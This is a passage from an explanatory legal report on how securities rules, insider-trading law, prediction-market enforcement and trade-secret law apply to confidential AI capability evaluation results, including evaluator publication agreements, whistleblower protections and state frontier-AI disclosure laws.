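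The company may still tell such people if they owe it a duty of trust or confidence, as its lawyers and investment bankers do, or if they expressly agree to keep the information confidential. SEC staff do not require those who agree to confidentiality to also promise not to trade. A promise to obey the securities laws is not a substitute for the confidentiality agreement.

The SEC staff warn that a recipient who agrees to confidentiality and then trades could face insider trading liability, but a promise of confidentiality alone may not be enough to establish it. In 2004 the chief executive of Mamma.com, an internet search company, told the investor Mark Cuban in confidence about a coming share sale that would dilute existing shareholders. Cuban sold his entire stake before the announcement and avoided a loss of about $750,000. The SEC sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning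 that agreeing to keep a secret is different from agreeing not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case without settling that point, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A developer should therefore ask recipients to agree both to keep the information confidential and not to trade on it.

### How quickly the company must publish

If the speaker knows that the information is material and nonpublic, or is reckless in not knowing, the disclosure is intentional and the company must inform the public at the same time. An executive who decides halfway through a meeting with analysts to mention the March result has made an intentional disclosure, even though it was unplanned.

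After an unintentional disclosure, the company must publish promptly once a senior official learns of it and recognizes, or should plainly recognize, that the information was material and nonpublic. It must publish within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. If the official finds out at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, the company must publish by 11 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest; if the official finds out at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deadline is the opening of trading on Monday.

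A Form 8-K satisfies the rule, as does a widely distributed press release or a webcast announced in advance. A speech at an open shareholder meeting does not, unless the company broadcasts it. A quarterly report can work, but the SEC staff say a company must not bury the information or scatter it through the document. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold by changing one paragraph in a very long filing, which would be a poor model for this kind of disclosure.

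Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD directly. Shareholders cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 merely because a company failed to make a disclosure that was required only by Regulation FD.

### Siebel, AT&T and Netflix

Courts have seldom interpreted Regulation FD, because most companies accused of violating it settle. Siebel Systems, a software company, was an exception. Its chief financial officer met investors privately in April 2003 and told them that business activity was good or better and that the list of potential sales was growing. The shares rose about 8% the next day. The SEC sued, arguing that these remarks were more optimistic than the company's public statements. In 2005 a federal judge in New York dismissed *SEC v. Siebel Systems*, finding that the private remarks conveyed the same substance as the public ones. The judge said that the rule did not require executives to repeat their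 public statements word for word, and that the SEC had put too much weight on verb tenses and syntax.

In early 2016 AT&T was selling fewer new smartphones than analysts expected and was heading for a third consecutive quarter of disappointing revenue. According to the SEC, investor relations staff telephoned analysts at about 20 firms individually and gave them internal sales figures so that they would lower their forecasts. The analysts lowered them, and AT&T narrowly beat the new average forecast. The company replied that the figures were immaterial and that the SEC's rule against selective disclosure violated its freedom of speech. In 2022 the judge in *SEC v. AT&T* rejected the free speech argument and left the remaining questions for trial. AT&T then settled for $6.25 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and three employees paid $25,000 each.

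An AI executive who has said publicly that a model is on schedule, and then tells a fund manager that it is "coming along well", is in much the same position as Siebel's finance chief. The case is much more like AT&T's if the company knows that the model has crossed a threshold and will be late, and its staff privately encourage analysts to move sales from June to September in their forecasts.

In its 2013 report on Netflix, the SEC considered whether a public post can count as selective disclosure. In July 2012, Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched more than a billion hours in June. Over 200,000 people followed the page, but Netflix had never told investors to look there for company news, and it issued no press release or Form 8-K. Its shares rose from $70.45 at the time of the post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading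 day, though they had begun rising before the post. The SEC took no enforcement action. It said companies may announce news on social media if they have told investors in advance which accounts they will use.

### Applying the rule to the March result

Giving the result to an outside evaluator such as METR does not trigger Regulation FD, because METR is not a broker, an adviser or a fund. If the evaluator also manages money or sells advice about shares, the disclosure would trigger the rule unless a confidentiality agreement covers it. The agreement should also bar the evaluator's staff from trading, because Regulation FD does not.

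The cloud company is harder to classify because it is both a supplier and a shareholder. As Free Writings explains, the SEC meant to leave ordinary business communications with suppliers, customers and partners outside Regulation FD. That would include telling the cloud company's planners that the developer will need 40% more capacity next year, but not telling the people who manage its stake that a model has crossed a threshold, because they might well buy or sell shares. An express confidentiality agreement would satisfy the rule, but the cloud company may not want to sign one that covers the threshold, because it could not safely sell its shares until the news was out. It may instead prefer that only its planners receive information and that they keep it from the investment team.

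A customer with early access to the model is normally outside the rule for the same reason as a supplier. Banks and hedge funds need more care because they are also brokers or investment managers, and the text of the rule makes no exception for a department that uses the model only to write code or analyze documents. A developer should have them sign a confidentiality agreement before they log in that covers what they learn about the model's performance as well as any documents they receive.

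The developer cannot tell a fund manager the result privately unless the manager first agrees to keep it confidential. Many will refuse, because they would then have to stop trading. The manager may still ask harmless-looking questions. Companies are allowed to supply minor facts that a skilled analyst combines with public information to reach an important conclusion, known as building a mosaic. This is riskier for AI models because the size and dates of a training run may let an expert estimate performance fairly well. Confirming an old forecast can also convey something new. "We're still comfortable with June" means little in January, but if the developer repeats it in late May, after the outside tests, it suggests that the model passed.

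Journalists are not among the recipients listed in Regulation FD, so an interview with one does not breach it. But the interview does not make the information public until an article appears. An embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, protects the launch date, and the developer should add a ban on trading. In the 1980s a *Wall Street Journal* columnist told a stockbroker what his coming columns would say, and both were convicted after the broker traded on the tips.

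An ordinary employee who posts the result online against company policy is not speaking for the company, so the post does not breach Regulation FD. The company may still have to respond to the leak under Nasdaq's rules. A post by the chief executive can breach the regulation if the company has not issued a notice telling investors to follow that account. Companies also need to control who can post in an executive's name. In 2023 a public relations firm used the accounts of the chief executive of DraftKings, a sports betting company, to describe "really strong growth" before the quarterly results were out. DraftKings had the posts removed within about half an hour but did not give the information to all investors for another week. It paid $200,000 to settle with the SEC in 2024.

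### What a confidential report to government leaves unprotected

A developer can give the result to a government testing institute without publishing it, because government agencies are not among the recipients listed in Regulation FD either. State bodies that invest are an exception. Singapore, for example, has an AI safety institute and a sovereign wealth fund, GIC, which invested in Anthropic while the company was private. A developer could send a finding to the institute without falling under Regulation FD, but would need a confidentiality agreement to send it to GIC.

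Even without a breach, the developer has little protection, because Regulation FD does not require the agency to keep the report secret and marking it "confidential" does not oblige the recipient to do so. An official might describe the result to a lobbyist who advises hedge funds, or the agency might publish its own assessment before the launch. The report may also become a record that anyone can request. The developer should agree in writing with the agency on who may read the report, whether they may trade, and how much notice the agency will give before publishing anything. It should also mark the passages that could affect share prices, because engineers at a testing institute may see a score as only a technical fact.

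### Who may not trade

The oldest branch of insider trading law covers people who trade in their own company's shares. Directors and employees owe a duty to the shareholders, so they must either disclose what they know or refrain from trading. If the March result is material, this rule applies to the two executives who planned to sell shares in the spring.

The misappropriation theory covers people who owe the shareholders no duty but deceive whoever gave them the information. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the theory in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning to bid for Pillsbury, a food company. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed Pillsbury's shareholders no duty, but the Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly trading on their information.

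The theory applies to people at private developers too, because the source of the information doesn't need to have listed shares. An OpenAI employee who learned in advance that a new model was disappointing, and secretly bet against CoreWeave's shares, could be liable for deceiving OpenAI. The same is true of evaluators, contractors and early customers who have promised confidentiality.

Passing information to someone who trades on it can also be illegal. Under *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a tip is illegal only if the person giving it breaches a duty in return for some personal benefit, and the person who trades knows or has reason to know of the breach. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court confirmed that making a gift of information to a relative who trades satisfies the benefit requirement. *Dirks* concerned an analyst who learned of a huge fraud from a former insurance executive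 and warned his clients while trying to expose it. The Court found no violation, because the executive wanted to reveal the fraud and gained nothing. An AI researcher who tells an outsider about a hidden safety problem for similar reasons would probably not be tipping illegally, but might still be breaking a contract.

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012 confirms that insider trading law also applies to members of Congress, their staff, executive branch employees and judges, and that they owe a duty of trust to the government and the public. Members of Congress and senior officials must report most share trades within 45 days, so an official could buy shares after a confidential briefing on an AI system and report the purchase only after the system launches. The law is also hard to enforce. The Justice Department investigated Senator Richard Burr, who sold shares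 in February 2020 while receiving briefings on COVID-19, but it brought no charges. Burr said he had relied on public news reports.

The STOCK Act does not cover state employees, such as those at California's emergency services office, which receives reports from frontier developers under a state safety law. Prosecutors would have to rely on the misappropriation theory of insider trading, and their case would be easier to prove if the employee had signed a confidentiality agreement.

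### Trading in another company's shares

In August 2016 the chief executive of Medivation, a cancer drug company, emailed senior staff that Pfizer was keen to buy the company. Within minutes Matthew Panuwat, a Medivation executive who worked on business deals, bought options on shares in Incyte, another cancer drug company of similar size. When news of the takeover broke, Incyte's shares rose about 8%, and Panuwat made roughly $107,000. The SEC sued him in 2021 for what commentators call shadow trading, or using inside information about one company to trade in another.

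A California jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. That September the judge refused him a new trial and ordered him to pay about $321,000, three times his profit, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*. The judge reasoned that news about Medivation could be material to Incyte's investors because the two companies were connected within a niche part of the drug industry. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the result, it will be the first federal appeals court to recognize the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

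The appeal depends heavily on Medivation's trading policy, which prohibited employees from using inside information to trade in the securities of "another publicly traded company", including significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors. Panuwat says the list was complete and did not cover Incyte. The trial judge read "including" as introducing examples. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat Oral Argument* (2026) reports that at the June 11 hearing, Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while Judge Jacqueline Nguyen suggested that the policy's drafters had known what they were doing. The firm thought that a new trial was the most Panuwat could realistically hope for. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

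VanDyke also asked whether a written policy overrides the general duty not to misuse an employer's information. If it does, a narrow policy could let employees make trades that the law would otherwise forbid. If not, employees could be punished for trades their employer chose not to ban. A developer can largely avoid the problem by prohibiting trades in any company whose shares the information could affect, without adding a list of companies.

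Capability findings can affect other companies more directly than Medivation's news affected Incyte. Investors bought Incyte because they thought it might be the next takeover target, whereas a new model may take another company's customers. It is hard to decide which companies to count as affected. A finding about legal work clearly concerns companies that sell legal research, but a general improvement in reasoning matters slightly to almost every listed company. The materiality test should exclude most of these remote effects, but it gives little practical help to an employee deciding whether to buy a bank's shares.

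### Bets on prediction markets

Employees can also profit from inside knowledge without buying shares. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, users can buy contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as the release of an AI model. OpenAI dismissed an employee who "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to an internal message reported by *Wired* and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not identify the employee or describe the trades, so it is unclear whether the information included a capability finding.

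Federal prosecutors brought a larger case in May 2026 against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland. They allege that he looked up confidential data on the year's most popular searches, bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon", and made a profit of about $1.2 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The data concerned search rankings rather than Google's AI models, but staff at any AI developer could misuse a launch date or a test score in the same way.

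Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) examines the two main legal theories behind the charges. To prove wire fraud, the government must show that the employee took property. In July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, who had traded on advance knowledge of which digital artworks the marketplace OpenSea would feature on its homepage. The court held that confidential business information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company. Prosecutors have therefore described at length how Google earns money from keeping its search rankings secret until publication. They could make much the same argument about an unreleased model's score, but would have more trouble with something trivial, such as its name.

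Commodities fraud does not require property, but the government has to show that the contract was a swap or another instrument covered by the Commodity Exchange Act. The act defines swaps to include contracts that depend on events with potential financial, economic or commercial consequences. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the act, considers event contracts to be swaps, and its enforcement director called the idea that insider trading is allowed on prediction markets a "myth", according to Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026).

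Courts may disagree. *A Swap By Any Other Name, Part II* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that federal appeals judges in a separate dispute appeared skeptical that sports contracts are swaps. Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss his case. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), his lawyers argue that the government's definition would turn even a charity raffle into a financial instrument, that US law does not cover a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google.

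A bet on an AI model is an easier case for the government than a bet on search rankings. News about models has moved the shares of chipmakers, cloud companies and software firms, so a release has economic consequences. Some contracts about a single listed developer might be security-based swaps, which the SEC regulates.

The law also bars government employees from using nonpublic government information to trade commodities. Prosecutors have charged Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, with breaking this rule by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation that Van Dyke had helped plan. He allegedly won more than $400,000. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on December 7, according to ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026). An official who bet on a model's launch after reading a confidential test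 report could face the same charge.

In a third case, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over bets on companies the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). Outside evaluators may recognize their own position here, because they, like auditors, see confidential results from many companies.

Even a small bet by an employee can do damage by moving the odds. If the market's estimate that a model will launch by June 30 jumps from 20% to 90% overnight, competitors learn something about the schedule without seeing a document. Some people value prediction markets because informed bets make the odds more accurate, but the employee is profiting from information that belongs to the developer, at the expense of the people on the losing side of the bet.

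### Controls and how they fail

The simplest control is a list of everyone who knows the result and the date each person learned it. EU law requires such lists for inside information, and although US law does not, a list lets a company warn people promptly and helps investigators later. At an AI developer, the list can miss people who learn what a model does by using it. Sixty employees may have seen the March score, but if six hundred are writing code with the same model, many of them could guess the score. The company then has to treat everyone with access to the model as a potential insider.

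Most listed companies also bar staff from trading the company's shares from around the end of each quarter until shortly after results are published, but capability findings can arrive at any time. If the March result arrives while staff are free to trade, the company has to impose a special ban on those who know, and anyone who receives the notice or hears about it can infer that something important has happened. A developer that makes a significant finding every few weeks might have to keep a ban in place almost permanently, which would be hard on employees who receive much of their pay in shares.

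Advance trading plans offer a partial solution. Under SEC Rule 10b5-1, an insider can arrange future sales while unaware of any material nonpublic information, and the sales may go ahead even if the insider later learns some. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first sale. If the two executives adopted their plans in good faith in November, they can sell in the spring. If they had only considered selling, they must wait until the result is public or no longer material. The rule leaves some room for abuse, because an executive who hears good news can cancel a planned sale, and insider trading law covers only actual purchases and sales.

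Companies often require senior staff to get approval before each trade. This works for brokerage accounts in the employee's own name, but a company is unlikely to spot a pseudonymous account on a prediction market. Sidley notes that many trading policies focus on listed securities and do not mention prediction markets. If a policy did mention them, employees could no longer say it didn't cover them, though their trades might be no easier to detect. The platforms can do more than employers can. In June, one of the largest announced that it would require certain users to verify their employer before trading in markets with a high risk of insider trading.

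The remaining control is to shorten the period during which anyone has an advantage. The developer can publish the model's safety documents, its launch announcement and any SEC filing together before the stock market opens, and lift staff trading restrictions only after investors have had time to react. AI companies often prefer to announce models at 10 a.m. in California, which is 1 p.m. in New York, while the market is open. The timing also depends on other people keeping quiet. An evaluator may publish on its own schedule, a customer may boast about early access, or a draft may end up somewhere public, as Anthropic's Mythos announcement did. Drafting a short Form 8-K in March, and updating it as the tests continue, would let the developer respond within hours if the news came out before June.

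## Deciding whether an evaluation result is a trade secret

The steps that keep insiders from trading on the March result also help to protect it as a trade secret. If the result qualifies and an employee takes it to a rival, the developer can usually sue the rival too, provided the rival knew where the information came from, and can ask a court to stop both the employee and the rival from using it. Without trade secret protection, the developer has only its contracts, which bind only the people who signed them.

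### The legal definition

The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Proper means include independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by examining it).

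The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every state except New York has adopted in some form, has almost the same definition. Under California's version, a defendant who says that the information was easy to find has to prove it. FOIA's definition is narrower, so information that counts as a trade secret in a lawsuit may not count as one under FOIA.

Trade secrets are not registered, and *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) points out that their status is often confirmed only in litigation. Meanwhile, companies have an incentive to treat anything arguable as protected. A developer therefore has to make its own honest assessment first.

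### Five items in one memo

Suppose that by late April the developer has repeated the March test ten times. An internal memo records that the model crossed the threshold and succeeded in nine of the ten. The memo also includes the prompts and software tools the testers used, a list of approaches that failed, and a forecast that the next model will do the same job in a day.

The list of failures has the best claim to protection. Hattingh includes knowledge of what does not work among the AI information that can qualify, and the official commentary on the Uniform Act gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. A rival with the list could save months of work and a lot of computing power, and the launch will not reveal what the list contains. Enforcement is difficult, however, because a rival uses such a list by not running certain experiments, which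 leaves very little evidence.

The prompts and tools are methods, which the federal act expressly covers. A model that fails when asked plainly may succeed with better instructions and software, which can take weeks to find. The prompts and tools can stay valuable after the launch if the developer keeps them for internal use, but they will lose that value if they ship as part of the product.

A forecast can also qualify as a trade secret, since rivals could use it to set their own budgets and launch dates. Its value depends on what the developer knows that others don't. If the forecast only extends a trend in published scores, a rival can readily work it out.

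The score is harder to classify. Before the launch, a rival might use it to decide whether to hurry its own model or cut its prices. Afterward, customers and researchers can run similar tests and get roughly the same number. The bare fact that the model crossed the threshold has the weakest claim to trade secret protection, because a rival learns the least from it and the developer will probably have to act on it in ways that outsiders notice.

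The developer must take reasonable precautions to keep all five secret. Sixty readers are not too many if they need the information and have promised confidentiality. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a court could accept that many readers on the same conditions. But the developer should keep the failed approaches in a separate file with a shorter access list, so that it can brief a large group about the threshold without circulating its most valuable secrets.

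### Whether the achievement itself can qualify

Hattingh argues that the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a capability could itself be a trade secret, if the developer treats it as one and revealing it would weaken the developer's competitive position. The federal definition is not limited to methods and requires only potential value.

Knowing that something is possible can also be worth a great deal. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote after the Second World War that the most important thing to reveal about atomic explosives was that they existed, because scientists work differently on a problem they know has an answer. Suppose a rival could spend $400 million on training a model to do AI research, and success would be worth $1.5 billion. If the rival puts the chance of success at 20%, the expected return is $300 million, which is $100 million less than the cost. If it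 hears that another developer has succeeded and raises its estimate to 60%, the expected return rises to $900 million, which is $500 million more than the cost, even though the rival has learned nothing about the method.

That seems enough to show value, at least for a result that surprises the industry. But the value may not last. The developer intends to advertise the capability in June, and a lawsuit begun in April might not reach its first important hearing before then. Neither act sets a minimum lifetime for a secret, but damages for one that would have come out anyway are likely to be limited to the rival's head start. The claim would be weaker in New York, whose courts still draw on the Restatement of Torts, a 1939 summary of the law. The Restatement excluded information about "single or ephemeral events" in a business, and gave the date for bringing out a new model as an example.

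Another problem is that others may reproduce the result. Once the developer sells access to the model, buyers can lawfully test it. A rival may also discover the same ability in its own model before June. Both companies can then hold the same secret, but it is worth less to each.

Publicity can end protection even earlier. AI companies often hint at upcoming capabilities, and an executive who tells a podcast that the research team "barely writes code anymore" has disclosed much of the March result. An accidental leak has the same effect. After *Fortune* reported on the Mythos draft, Anthropic could hardly have claimed that the abilities it described were still secret, and a court might have doubted that the company took reasonable precautions, since it had left the draft where outsiders could find it.

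A developer may also want secrecy because it fears that news of a crossed threshold would alarm customers or attract regulators. Avoiding embarrassment is probably not enough by itself to make a result a trade secret, because the statutory test is about the value other people could gain from the information. The developer should write down which rivals would use the news and how, since courts expect that kind of detail. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that xAI's request to block a California law on training data failed partly because xAI described its supposed secrets in general, abstract terms.

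Hattingh's reading of the statute is therefore sound, but it will seldom help a developer for long. This is consistent with Anthropic's conduct in November, when it told every investor that it had met its threshold but withheld the forecasts and the estimates of algorithmic progress.

### What evaluators may publish

Giving the memo to an outside evaluator does not end its secrecy if the evaluator has promised confidentiality. But an evaluator that can't publish anything is of little use to the public, so the contract has to divide control over the report. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies privately sought significant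 control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. The prompts and tools in the memo are an example, because they are valuable secrets that an evaluator needs in order to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to find out what the model can do.

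According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, a METR team has employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic named computing and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides whether a passage belongs to one of them. These terms look narrower than those of METR's November 5 study, which let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information, but how much narrower depends on how broad the categories are and how Anthropic applies them.

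Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports may not publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they are asked to judge whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's. They may also criticize Anthropic's conduct during the review.

In November, OpenAI made agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for resolving disputes, "cool off periods" related to conflicts of interest, and the time between a finding and its publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

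Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI will receive the report in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other nonpublic information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It can also take a disagreement to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

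The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. For unreleased capabilities, this restriction matters more than any right to redact. If Transluce obtained the March result, some directors would learn of it, but the public would not while the model remained internal.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which are somewhat different. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The ban on hiding unfavorable findings is welcome but hard to enforce, because evidence against a model is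 often also confidential.

The right to describe such limits, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", has already proved useful by alerting outsiders to a dispute between Apollo and OpenAI, though they can't tell who is right. In early December, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope of the assessment. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization.

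A contract for the April tests should also state who owns the prompts and tools, since both sides may have contributed to them. An evaluator's test questions may be its trade secret, and the developer may need permission to include them in a report to a regulator. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires. Martinez, writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, warns that this exception probably does not cover disclosures that the law only permits, and recommends naming the expected safety disclosures in the contract.

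Evaluators' security also matters because developers choose whom to trust with their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had tried in May to reach internal data through a system left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Anthropic and OpenAI now have evaluators work on company devices in company offices, which reduces this risk but does not stop an evaluator from remembering a list of failed approaches on their next assignment. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

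### Sharing a secret with legislators

A developer can refuse to share a trade secret even with someone who offers to keep it confidential, unless a law requires disclosure. On December 4, 2026, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told the House of Commons business committee that the company could not provide METR's unredacted November report, for the commercial reasons it had already given METR. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

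Byrne is right that trade secrets can survive confidential disclosure, which is different from publication. Anthropic's concern is also reasonable, because parliamentary privilege would make it very hard to sue a committee that decided to publish what it had received. A promise of confidentiality from legislators is therefore weaker than one from METR. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly lets Anthropic withhold information from outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat it as confidential, though the policy describes such cases as uncommon.

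### People whom a contract cannot silence

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement can still report wrongdoing. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, individuals are not liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or refer to a policy that does. An employer can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from someone who did not receive this notice.

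The immunity requires a suspected violation of law. Crossing a threshold in a company's voluntary policy is not normally a violation, but misleading investors about the crossing would be. The immunity's text also refers only to trade secret law, so it does not expressly prevent a claim for breach of contract.

SEC Rule 21F-17 fills part of that gap. It bars anyone from impeding a person's communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects outside evaluators as well as employees, and it applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements contained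 a similar waiver and required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities.

California protects some reports that involve no suspected crime or fraud. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Martinez quotes the act's definition of a catastrophic risk, which includes a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

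SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who ran the March test might qualify, but a finance employee who read the memo would not, and neither would METR's staff. A research result may also be alarming without yet posing a specific danger.

None of these rules lets someone post the score online or give it to a newspaper. Anthropic promises in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* not to use non-disparagement clauses to discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. This lets an employee say the company is taking too much risk, but it does not release them from a duty to protect trade secrets.

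### Trade secrets in securities filings

A listed developer cannot excuse a misleading filing, or the omission of something that Item 303 requires, by pointing out that the truth was a trade secret. Several SEC rules protect confidential material, but less than lawyers sometimes expect. Rule 406 covers registration statements and other filings under the Securities Act of 1933, and Rule 24b-2 covers reports under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Under both, the company omits the confidential passage from the public document, sends it to the SEC separately and explains which FOIA exemption applies. Companies have mainly used these rules for exhibits, which are the contracts and other documents attached to a filing. SEC staff have long said that, except in unusual cases, information that the disclosure rules require is not suitable for confidential treatment.

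Since 2019, Item 601(b)(10) of Regulation S-K has let a company redact terms from a material contract without applying first, if the terms are not material and the company customarily and actually treats them as private. The company must mark where the redactions are, and the SEC staff can ask to see the full text. If the March result leads the developer to sign a large computing contract, the developer could probably redact the price of each server. It could not redact a clause that doubles its payments once a model reaches a certain score, if the doubling would matter to investors.

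Rule 83 covers information a company gives the SEC outside its filings. Suppose the SEC staff ask why the developer thinks a long delay is unlikely. The developer can answer in a letter that includes the forecast from its memo, mark those pages as confidential and publish a redacted version. The SEC normally decides whether the confidentiality request is justified only if someone asks for the pages under FOIA. The forecast may satisfy the staff, but investors won't see it, so the developer must still publish any information the filing requires.

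A developer should also keep its legal positions consistent. If it sues a former employee, claiming that the score's secrecy is worth $500 million, shareholders will quote that figure to argue that the score was material. The score may be worth more to a rival than to an investor, but the developer would have to explain the difference to a judge.

Often it can give investors what they need by describing the consequence of a result. The May report might include this passage:

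"An unreleased model has performed better than we expected at AI research, which has triggered additional safety requirements under our own policy. We expect to spend about $300 million more than planned on security and computing capacity this year. We may release the model up to three months late, which could reduce third-quarter revenue."

Anyone who reads the safety policy will conclude that the model crossed the threshold, so the developer gives up that fact, which has the weakest claim to protection. The score, the prompts and tools, the failed approaches and the forecast remain secret. Rivals could infer something about the forecast from a separate figure for extra computing capacity, which is a reason to combine that figure with the one for security, unless the split is itself material. The details of the passage also have to be true. If the memo shows that the model did exactly what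 the company had predicted, "better than we expected" would mislead investors. If investors could not understand the size of the delay without knowing the score, the developer would have to publish the score as well.

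## Redacting legally required reports, and challenging the requirement in court

In its May report, the hypothetical developer tells investors what the March result will cost them without giving the score. When the model launches in June, state safety laws will require a second public document, and the developer will again have to decide which passages to remove.

Three states have passed such laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is already in force. New York's governor signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures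 Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day. Illinois adopted it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

### What a developer must publish, and when

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Most duties fall on large developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

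A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using its models internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

It must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Illinois requires the framework only from January 2028 but sets no separate start date for transparency reports. They are apparently due from January 2027, which is odd because they must summarize assessments made under the framework.

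None of the laws requires a public report on a model that only the developer's own staff use. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. The outside evaluators who start work in April therefore don't trigger the report. A bank that gets early access in May and uses the model for its ordinary work probably does, so the developer would have to publish the report in May rather than June. Large developers must also send a state agency regular summaries of risks from internal use, but these are confidential.

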